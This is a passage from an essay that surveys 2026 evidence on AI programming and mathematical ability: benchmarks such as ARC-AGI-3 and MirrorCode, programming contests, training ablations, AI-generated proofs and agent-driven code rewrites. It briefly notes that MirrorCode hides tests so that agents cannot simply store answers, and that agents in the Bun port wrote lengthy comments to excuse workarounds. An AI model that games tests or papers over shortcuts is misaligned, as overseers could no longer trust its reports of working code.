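| Up to five rounds, seeing the output each time | 5 |
| As an agent with unlimited runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| As an agent with unlimited runs, free to use other languages | 79 |

The test conditions therefore set the ceiling, at least for this model. Eight independent attempts couldn't have shown this, because the model starts each one without seeing its earlier failures. Pass@k doesn't measure how much the model could improve by learning from a failure before trying again.

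### From a failed guess to a working program

A small example shows why running the code matters so much. Suppose the task is to read two digits and print their sum. A reasonable first guess is

`,>,<[->+<]>.`

This program reads the digits into two cells, moves the contents of the first, one unit at a time, into the second, and prints the result. Given 2 and 3, it prints `e`. Computers store characters as numbers, and the codes for "2" and "3" are 50 and 51, which add up to 101, the code for "e". A programmer who sees the `e` can work this out and subtract 48 before printing, so that the program prints 5. But given 7 and 5, the corrected program prints `<`, because it can only print one character and the answer has two digits. The next version has to split the total into tens and units, and the programmer must keep track of which cell holds which.

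Sharma and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 dealt with a problem labelled E04. It first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand and submitted it, but the program failed. An agent learns only how many of the six hidden tests its program passed, not which inputs went wrong, so it has little information to help it find the bug.

Opus then wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. In Python it could name the memory cells, and it could write one function for a task such as printing a multi-digit number and reuse it wherever needed. The Python program produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, 13 times as much as Opus had written by hand, and this version passed all six tests.

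The instructions didn't suggest this method. When the researchers forbade it, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64. Opus didn't need Python specifically, since it solved 63 problems when it generated the code from JavaScript and 55 from Rust.

The better conditions didn't help every model. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 24.7%, and Haiku solved hardly any more Brainfuck problems when it could run more programs. Written advice to generate the code from another language made almost no difference to weaker models. When the researchers gave them working Python functions for doing this, but no solved problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 problems solved to 64, while Haiku rose from four to seven. Sonnet apparently couldn't build the functions itself but could use them. Haiku's low score therefore came mostly from the model itself, unlike GPT-5.4's low early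 score, which came mostly from its tools and the limit on its attempts.

Much of the material was still familiar. The problems are textbook exercises, the languages have public documentation, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the models had never seen them. The strongest agents also succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a Python task. A human engineer would get credit for that, and companies do have in-house languages that appear nowhere on the internet. But the method works only when the model already knows what the program should do and needs a way to express it.

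### A model that has read nothing after 1930

Researchers can remove training data instead of looking for a language that has little of it. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. If the dates on those documents are right, it can't have read any Python. For comparison, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation. According to *Introducing talkie*, the modern models in these comparisons learned from the web.

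The makers tested such pairs of models on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems. They put some randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. In one problem, the model sees a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and has to write the function that decodes it. The encoder works on each letter like this:

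`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

Talkie correctly changed `+ 5` to `- 5` and left the rest of the line as it was. It had apparently connected decoding with undoing the shift, and found where the shift happens in an unfamiliar notation.

That is a real but very small case of learning from the prompt. Letter-shifting ciphers are much older than 1930, and the prompt supplied all the Python except one minus sign. A model that copied the line and changed a symbol at random might also have got it right in 100 attempts, so success on a single attempt would be much stronger evidence. AI Beat (2026) reports that talkie's working programs were "one-line programs or small modifications".

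Talkie's limits are hard to trace to one cause. It could not run its code, and being able to do so made a large difference for a modern model writing Brainfuck. Its training text was also of poor quality. AI Beat reports that a model learns only about 30% as efficiently from raw machine-read scans of old documents as from text that people have transcribed. Talkie may therefore program badly partly because it understands text poorly. The experiment tested what a model can do with a few examples after learning to predict old text, so it did not test reinforcement learning on code.

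### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in the tests described so far, the model also has to work out what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions explaining what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

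The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores nothing.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. It tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. So people have solved every game, but the average person would fail more than half of them. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum critic momom2 objects to the scoring for this reason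 and adds that it hardly measures performance above the human baseline.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two newer models, which scored no higher. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to turn it into a rule they could use. They also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.

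In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. It had tested this guess, but the level could be won without knowing the real rule, so the test didn't reveal the mistake. The second level required that rule, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus kept its theory despite the better evidence, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

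OpenAI blamed part of such failures on the software that connects a model to the game. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of moves and its own short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using the same set-up for every company keeps the comparison fair.

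Five weeks later the argument mattered much less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on games the public can't see, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. Better memory clearly helped both models, but most of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% must have come from the model itself. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

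ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the typical person, but this limit explains very little of the early failure. Under the scoring formula, a level that needed more actions than that would have earned about 4% at most.

Astra also learned quickly. In the runs where it could keep its reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Astra's runs were much more expensive than human play, however. The best one cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

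In separate tests, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze game called tu93, it began with a navigation program. It then added rules for combat, wrote another program to predict where the moving guards would go, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This comparison can expose a wrong theory before it spoils the next level, a check that Opus failed to make in ka59. Some outside developers had already built this kind of check into their software. One agent on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* must show that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before it may use another move on that rule.

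Hand-built help of this kind doesn't always work across games. In ARC Prize's early tests, one team's software raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Astra's official scores came without such help, so they are better evidence that the model itself can work out rules.

The games are still partly familiar to a model, because they use gravity, symmetry and objects that chase the player, which are common in video games. Companies can also generate practice games in the same style, and the foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning without having been given it. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

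Astra's weights stayed frozen while it played, so everything it learned about a game was in its context. Byrnes's objection to frozen weights concerns years of learning, but the designers meant each game to take a person about 20 minutes. The scores are therefore evidence against a weaker claim, that models can only repeat what they learned in training. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite endings and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

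### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped to develop, tests whether an agent can work out what a large program does and write a replacement without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists.

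Much of the work consists of small experiments. Suppose the documentation says that a command sorts names, but not whether capital letters come first. The agent can run the original on `b`, `A` and `a`, check the order of the output and write a matching rule. If a later test with an accented letter shows that the rule is incomplete, the agent can run the original on more accented letters and correct the rule. It must do this for every command while also designing the program as a whole.

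The new program has to print exactly what the original prints. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones will fail. Scoring happens on a separate system without the original, so the agent can't just call it.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The job took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Few users would notice this failure, but under MirrorCode's rules a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

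Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that makes Opus between six and 49 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic require a superhuman coder to be 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, so the range is too wide to show whether Opus was fast enough even on this one task.

At MirrorCode's launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes MirrorCode's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Epoch AI has since moved to a harder leaderboard with only the 15 larger programs, each written in two languages, so newer scores aren't comparable with the 56%. Epoch AI still describes the test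 as not fully solved.

Money and time matter more here than in the other tests. Epoch AI says many programming tests allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. A single attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. The new leaderboard allows ten billion tokens per attempt but stops after seven days, so it would cut a run like that short. A failure on the largest programs may therefore mean the model needed more time. But a bigger budget can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 does better than the previous year's models, because those models were limited to simple programs.

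Most of the original programs are open-source, so the models probably saw them in training and may have rebuilt them partly from memory. Epoch AI checked for signs that models remembered the code. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if success depended mainly on memory. Some tasks also require a different programming language from the original, such as Ada, which is fairly rare. A model can't solve these by copying the original word for word, but it could still remember how the original was organised. Epoch AI accepts that memory may have helped but expects the results to carry over to unseen programs.

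The agent can also run the original program as often as it needs to and find out in seconds exactly how it behaves in any situation. An engineer replacing an old system may have nearly the same advantage, but one building something new has to learn what the software should do from customers, who may not know yet or may disagree with each other.

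## Contests against the best programmers and problems no one had solved

Few of the tests on unfamiliar material compared models with strong programmers. Programming contests give AI systems and the best human programmers the same new problems and time limit.

### Contests under the same rules

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). That summer, OpenAI had ranked sixth against 330 contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal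 level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI used a group of general reasoning models, none trained specially for the event.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's strongest competitors to each of its two annual finals. Problems in the algorithm final have exact answers that a program must find quickly. In the heuristic final, nobody knows the best answer, and programs compete for the highest score. An OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. He won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025).

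In July 2026, OpenAI won both finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to suit people. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the winning score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm final and the runner-up 4,300. The system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. One of the five took about three hours and another took longer, with several failed attempts at each. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

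These are clear wins, but the rules made only some of the conditions equal. The AtCoder system had no internet access and the same time as the finalists, but it also had software for spending extra computing power on each problem, with no limit to make that power comparable to a person's. An algorithm contest also can't show that a model can do things people don't know how to do, because the people who set the problems normally solve them first. The finalists failed to find in seven hours a solution that a problem's author had found with more time. Contest problems are also short and scored exactly, unlike most everyday engineering work.

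Heuristic contests are better evidence of originality, because an entrant can beat the setters' own solution. In one four-hour AtCoder contest, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI came first against 804 people. Its algorithm did better than the one the setters had intended.

### Where one system's points came from

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its contest systems, but NVIDIA has described each stage of a system that outscored the best human at the IOI. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) first measured the stages on a small model, using the six IOI 2025 problems. Each problem is worth 100 points and gives partial credit for solving restricted versions, called subtasks. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem.

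| Small model | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Before contest training, one attempt | 130 |
| After imitation, one attempt | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 |
| First round of choosing among many programs | 361 |
| After four more rounds, with feedback | 468 |

For the imitation stage, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote out its reasoning in 1.2 million attempts at contest problems. The small model learned to predict this text in three passes. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, receiving a reward only for full marks.

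The last two rows come from a procedure called GenCorrect, which does not change the model's weights. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The procedure groups similar programs, submits one from each of ten groups and gets back a score for every subtask. It then gives the model these scores and three of the earlier programs, and the model writes another 200. Suppose one program earned the marks for short lists and another earned those for lists without repeats. Both sets of marks count, and the model can use both programs when it writes new ones for long lists with repeats.

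GenCorrect added 177 points, imitation 150 and reinforcement learning 11. The last figure is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do, because the model did so little of it. Ficek and colleagues kept the version from step 39, when the model had made about 40,000 rollouts, not enough to cover the whole set of problems once. It had processed about 90 times as many examples during imitation. When they skipped imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score by only about 19 points. They attribute the small gains partly to giving a single reward for a rollout of up to 255,000 tokens, and to problems where every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

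The training did more than make the starting model's occasional successes reliable. Even with its best result on each subtask from 200 attempts, the starting model scored only 272, less than the trained model scored in a single attempt. Most of that gain came from imitating a stronger model, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

The trained model scored 461 when its best results over 200 attempts were counted, close to the 468 it reached with GenCorrect. GenCorrect may therefore mainly have given this model the benefit of many attempts with only 50 submissions.

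NVIDIA ran a model with 550 billion parameters on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold medal cutoff was 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access, but it used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors and could write up to 1,800 programs per problem.

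The team chose a less accurate version of the model so that it could write more programs. Storing the parameters less precisely lowered the model's single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let it produce text 3.7 times as fast. After the contest, five runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7. That average was higher than the best contestant's score, though at least one run scored below it.

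### Whose reasoning the large model copied

NVIDIA lacked the resources for reinforcement learning at this size, so the large model's contest training consisted only of imitation. But reinforcement learning had probably still contributed to its skill. The model had been through RLVR before NVIDIA began its contest training, and the reasoning it imitated came from GLM-5.2, another developer's reasoning model, which almost certainly owed part of its own skill to reinforcement learning. The large model's results therefore don't prove that imitation alone can produce a programmer better than any human.

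The teacher, GLM-5.2, wasn't better than the best humans on a single attempt either, scoring 66.0% on IOI 2025, below the gold-medal threshold of about 73%. The large model scored 59.4% after imitating GLM-5.2 and 50.7% after imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3%. It did better with the stronger teacher but scored below its teacher both times.

The teacher's skill isn't a strict limit on the student's. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, imitation brought the small model to 70.7%, compared with its teacher's 69.5%. This small gain could come from averaging out errors, as in the chess experiments. At the IOI, the system needed thousands of programs and the judge's feedback to beat the best human. The system's result is good evidence that imitation can pass on skills that reinforcement learning has produced elsewhere with little additional compute, but it doesn't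 show that text written by people would have been enough.

### Programs rewarded for speed

A program that passes every contest test gets full marks, even if a much faster one is possible. Rewarding speed gives a model something to improve after its program passes, and illustrates Demski's point that a computer can test work nobody knows how to do.

Suppose a program has to check whether a list contains any repeats. For a million items, comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting the list first takes about 20 million. For 100 items, the figures are 4,950 and about 700, and both methods finish almost instantly, so a test with only 100 items would hardly distinguish them.

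In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the tests in an existing set of contest exercises ran for less than a tenth of a second on average, so small disturbances on the computer could decide which program looked faster. Simply adding a reward for short running times brought little improvement. They therefore created larger tests, ran programs on separate machines to get steadier timings, and compared each program with human solutions to the same problem.

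After ordinary RLVR, 30.7% of a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts were both correct and fast enough to rank in the fastest half of human solutions. With rewards for speed, the figure was 50.4%, and the model solved about as many problems as before. *RLPF* (2026) found a similar benefit. When a model was rewarded only for correctness, 36.6% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward included performance.

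The gap remained when the models had ten attempts per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary RLVR produced a correct program in the fastest tenth on 7.4% of problems, while a version rewarded for speed did so on 18.6%. Chambon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned new ways of making programs fast. They may be right, but ten attempts are too few to rule out that the model only became more likely to write fast programs it could already produce.

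The experiment still relied on human solutions, since the most successful version of the reward used a threshold set at the fastest 30% of them. With any reward based on ranking against people, a program a thousand times faster than the best human one would earn no more than one that was slightly faster. The trained model was also still behind the best people at finding algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with input size. It found one in 13% of cases, compared with 22% for the fastest human submissions.

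OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 includes two results on speed that go beyond anything people had achieved. Both are major in theory, but neither gives programmers a faster program to use. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in less than n log n time, which had long been the barrier. The method replaces log n with log n to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999, so for a number with a billion digits it would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if everything else were equal. The release also includes a proof that matrix multiplication needs at most about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37, but the proof doesn't supply an algorithm.

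### A proof with no human original

The same release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game can be pictured as a set of dials with rules such as "dial B is three places ahead of dial A". If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by setting one dial, working out the others from the rules, and trying another starting position if they clash. But the conjecture implies that, if the dials have enough positions, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which no more than 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.

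The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard. No one had proved it, so the model had no human proof to copy. OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new. The best early evidence of their novelty comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years. On the night of the release, she sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them on his blog. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here turns a short answer into a much longer string, so that a few random checks can expose a false answer. Moshkovitz said this code differed from both the "long code" and the "short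 code" that researchers already knew, and she called its recursive construction "alien craziness".

She also found that the paper had irrelevant citations, lacked explanations and was almost unreadable without AI help. She had only an evening to read it, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. But an expert can recognise an unfamiliar construction before following every step, so her judgement of its novelty is stronger than her incomplete understanding might suggest.

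*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a later survey, reached a similar conclusion after looking for new devices in 38 of the release's 372 families of problems. An AI system read the papers and searched earlier work for similar ideas, so the assessments are provisional. The survey gives the central device in the Unique Games proof its highest grade, "new", meaning that the search found no precedent for it, although its parts are classical. The proof then applies an existing theorem, unchanged, to the device.

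However, Xie found no new theory on the scale of those that have reshaped whole areas of mathematics. Many of the other results apply established methods in new settings.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, the model did more than repeat expert opinion.

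Human experts were also making progress on Unique Games when OpenAI's proof appeared. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the proof. So people had already built many of the tools for the problem, which makes the model's success easier to understand but doesn't explain the new code.

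*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, which, like Unique Games, is a famous conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Additions and multiplications can compute the determinant efficiently even for large tables. The proofs show that no comparably efficient method exists for the permanent. The two companies proved different lower limits on the work required to compute it, so at least the details of their arguments differ.

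*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that the more complex a proposition was, the more likely an AI system was to prove it differently from people. The systems tended to rebuild an argument from basic results where people would cite a known shortcut. Such a proof may contain no new idea, but it is hard to explain as a copy of a particular human proof.

### Dividing the credit

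All these systems began with human text, unlike AlphaGo Zero, so we can't tell from their results what reinforcement learning would achieve alone. The new code in the Unique Games proof might depend mainly on knowledge from pretraining, on reasoning habits learned through RLVR, or on a search through many ideas. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model's training for us to tell which. For the small model in NVIDIA's system, where we can separate the stages, search added more points than either kind of training. The contribution of each stage could be very different for a mathematical proof.

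The effects of search and training are hard to separate in a proof from a third company. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence that settled a long-standing question about quantum computers. Turturean chose the scope of the problem and built the software, in which some copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas while others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work. The system may have found the decisive idea only because it made so many attempts, each very unlikely to produce it, or Anthropic's training may have made the idea fairly likely from the start.

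A comparison with the base model could help here too. Researchers could give it the same software, problem and amount of computing, and use Lean to reject false proofs. But only the company that trained the model has its base model.

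## Software work in companies and open projects

Engineers at work often lack the complete problem statement and quick verdict on correctness that programming contests provide. The performance of AI agents on this work depends a lot on how much of the missing information someone has already supplied. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell the agents.

### Translating a program that already works

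In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from forgetting to release it or releasing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

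He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others, which saw only the new code and not the first copy's reasoning, looked for errors. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would use and free it later, but Rust would already have freed it by then. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy caught the mistake.

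At first, none of the translated program worked. The agents fixed the compiler errors, got each command to start and then worked through Bun's tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output, and when something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. For example, when the agents began writing long comments to excuse workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

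This was easy to check because Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the tests didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in. The same 60,000 or so tests, with more than a million individual checks, could run on both the old program and the new one. Where the tests left something out, an agent could read the Zig code to see what the program did. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, much as the original programs did in MirrorCode.

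The old program is an imperfect specification, because agents can miss behaviour that isn't obvious from the code. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, a line of Zig added a file to a list while checking that something was true. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users get, so the released program never added the file, although the developers' version did.

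The new version of Bun fixed 128 old bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his computer, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version was already in wide use.

Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year seems reasonable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can take two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

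His estimate allows a rough comparison between Claude and the superhuman coder (SC), which has to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Three engineer-years are about 6,000 working hours. Sixty-four copies of Claude running day and night for 11 days come to about 17,000 hours, so each copy did about a third as much per hour as an engineer. If the average was only 16 copies, each did about 1.4 times as much. A copy translating a single file was probably far faster than a person, but reviews, test runs and repeated fixes took up much of the time. The project was therefore fast mostly because many copies worked at once. It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, probably less than three such engineers would cost for a year.

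The port also kept Bun's design. Sumner wanted the Rust to look like a transcription of the Zig so that his team could still maintain it, and the agents never had to decide how such a program should work. Kelley, who created Zig and has an interest in defending it, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner, when new to Zig, took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering", though Kelley considers that a healthy way to learn. If he is right about the original code, the port could improve on it and still fall short of what the best engineer would have written.

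GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer in charge, spent about three weeks of his own time on it and estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

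Sumner replaced everything at once, whereas Toub's team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, or proposed code changes, with automated tests and human review. Nobody read all of the new Rust, but each new component had to work alongside old ones that people were already using, which tested it further. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs.

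Before this project, a Microsoft job advertisement had set a more ambitious goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise several million lines in months. Sumner's pace works out at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so a million is no longer absurd. But he had written much of Bun and had a very thorough set of tests. Agents could translate a government payroll system just as quickly, but if it had few tests and the people who wrote it had retired, nobody would know whether the result was right.

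### Changes a maintainer would accept

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes to merge, and they reject plenty of code that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Cognition built around these decisions. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, setting out what a change to their own project would need before they would merge it. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, it earns marks for things like useful tests, keeping to the task and following the project's style.

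Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version, with model solutions that change 89% more lines. It also gives more weight to requirements that aren't stated in the instructions. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models still struggle to work out what users intend and to foresee the long-term effects of a change.

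When the test came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for the newer Fable model. The score differs from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because an acceptable change can earn less than full marks. At least 49% of Fable's changes must have met the essential requirements. If those changes earned 80% of the marks on average, the share was about 61%.

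Cognition gives no score for human engineers, so we can't tell how far 49% is from the best engineer's score. Its standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle problems in the original. Some code by excellent engineers would presumably lose marks too.

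Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points more than Kimi K3 on the older test and 6.2 points more on the new one (23.9% against 17.7%), so the benefit of the extra training carried over to larger and vaguer tasks. But SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on the older test and only sixth on the new one. Its score fell by 26 points, while Opus 5.5's fell by nine. The older test had apparently made SWE-2 look closer to the leading models than it was. Cognition published this result even though it is awkward for the company, which makes the test somewhat more credible.

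Over ten months, Microsoft merged 535 (about 61%) of the 878 pull requests that its Copilot agent had made to the core code of .NET, its platform for building software. Mistakes in that code can affect many other programs. Microsoft's engineers decided how to use the agent and remained responsible for everything they shipped, so the figure reflects the combined work of people and the agent.

### More code and somewhat more software

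A merged change isn't necessarily useful, and two studies from 2026 measured what happened to changes after they were merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly broken, but weaker evidence that the developers accomplished twice as much. People under orders to double their output might split one change into two, which would raise the count of pull requests without any more work getting done. Because the share of reversals stayed the same, the number of reversals doubled along with the number of changes. The share of reversals also leaves out most changes that make the code harder to work on, because developers usually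 reverse a change only when they notice that it has broken something.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One explanation is that much of the additional code wasn't worth releasing. Another is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding takes up a share f of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

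1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8)

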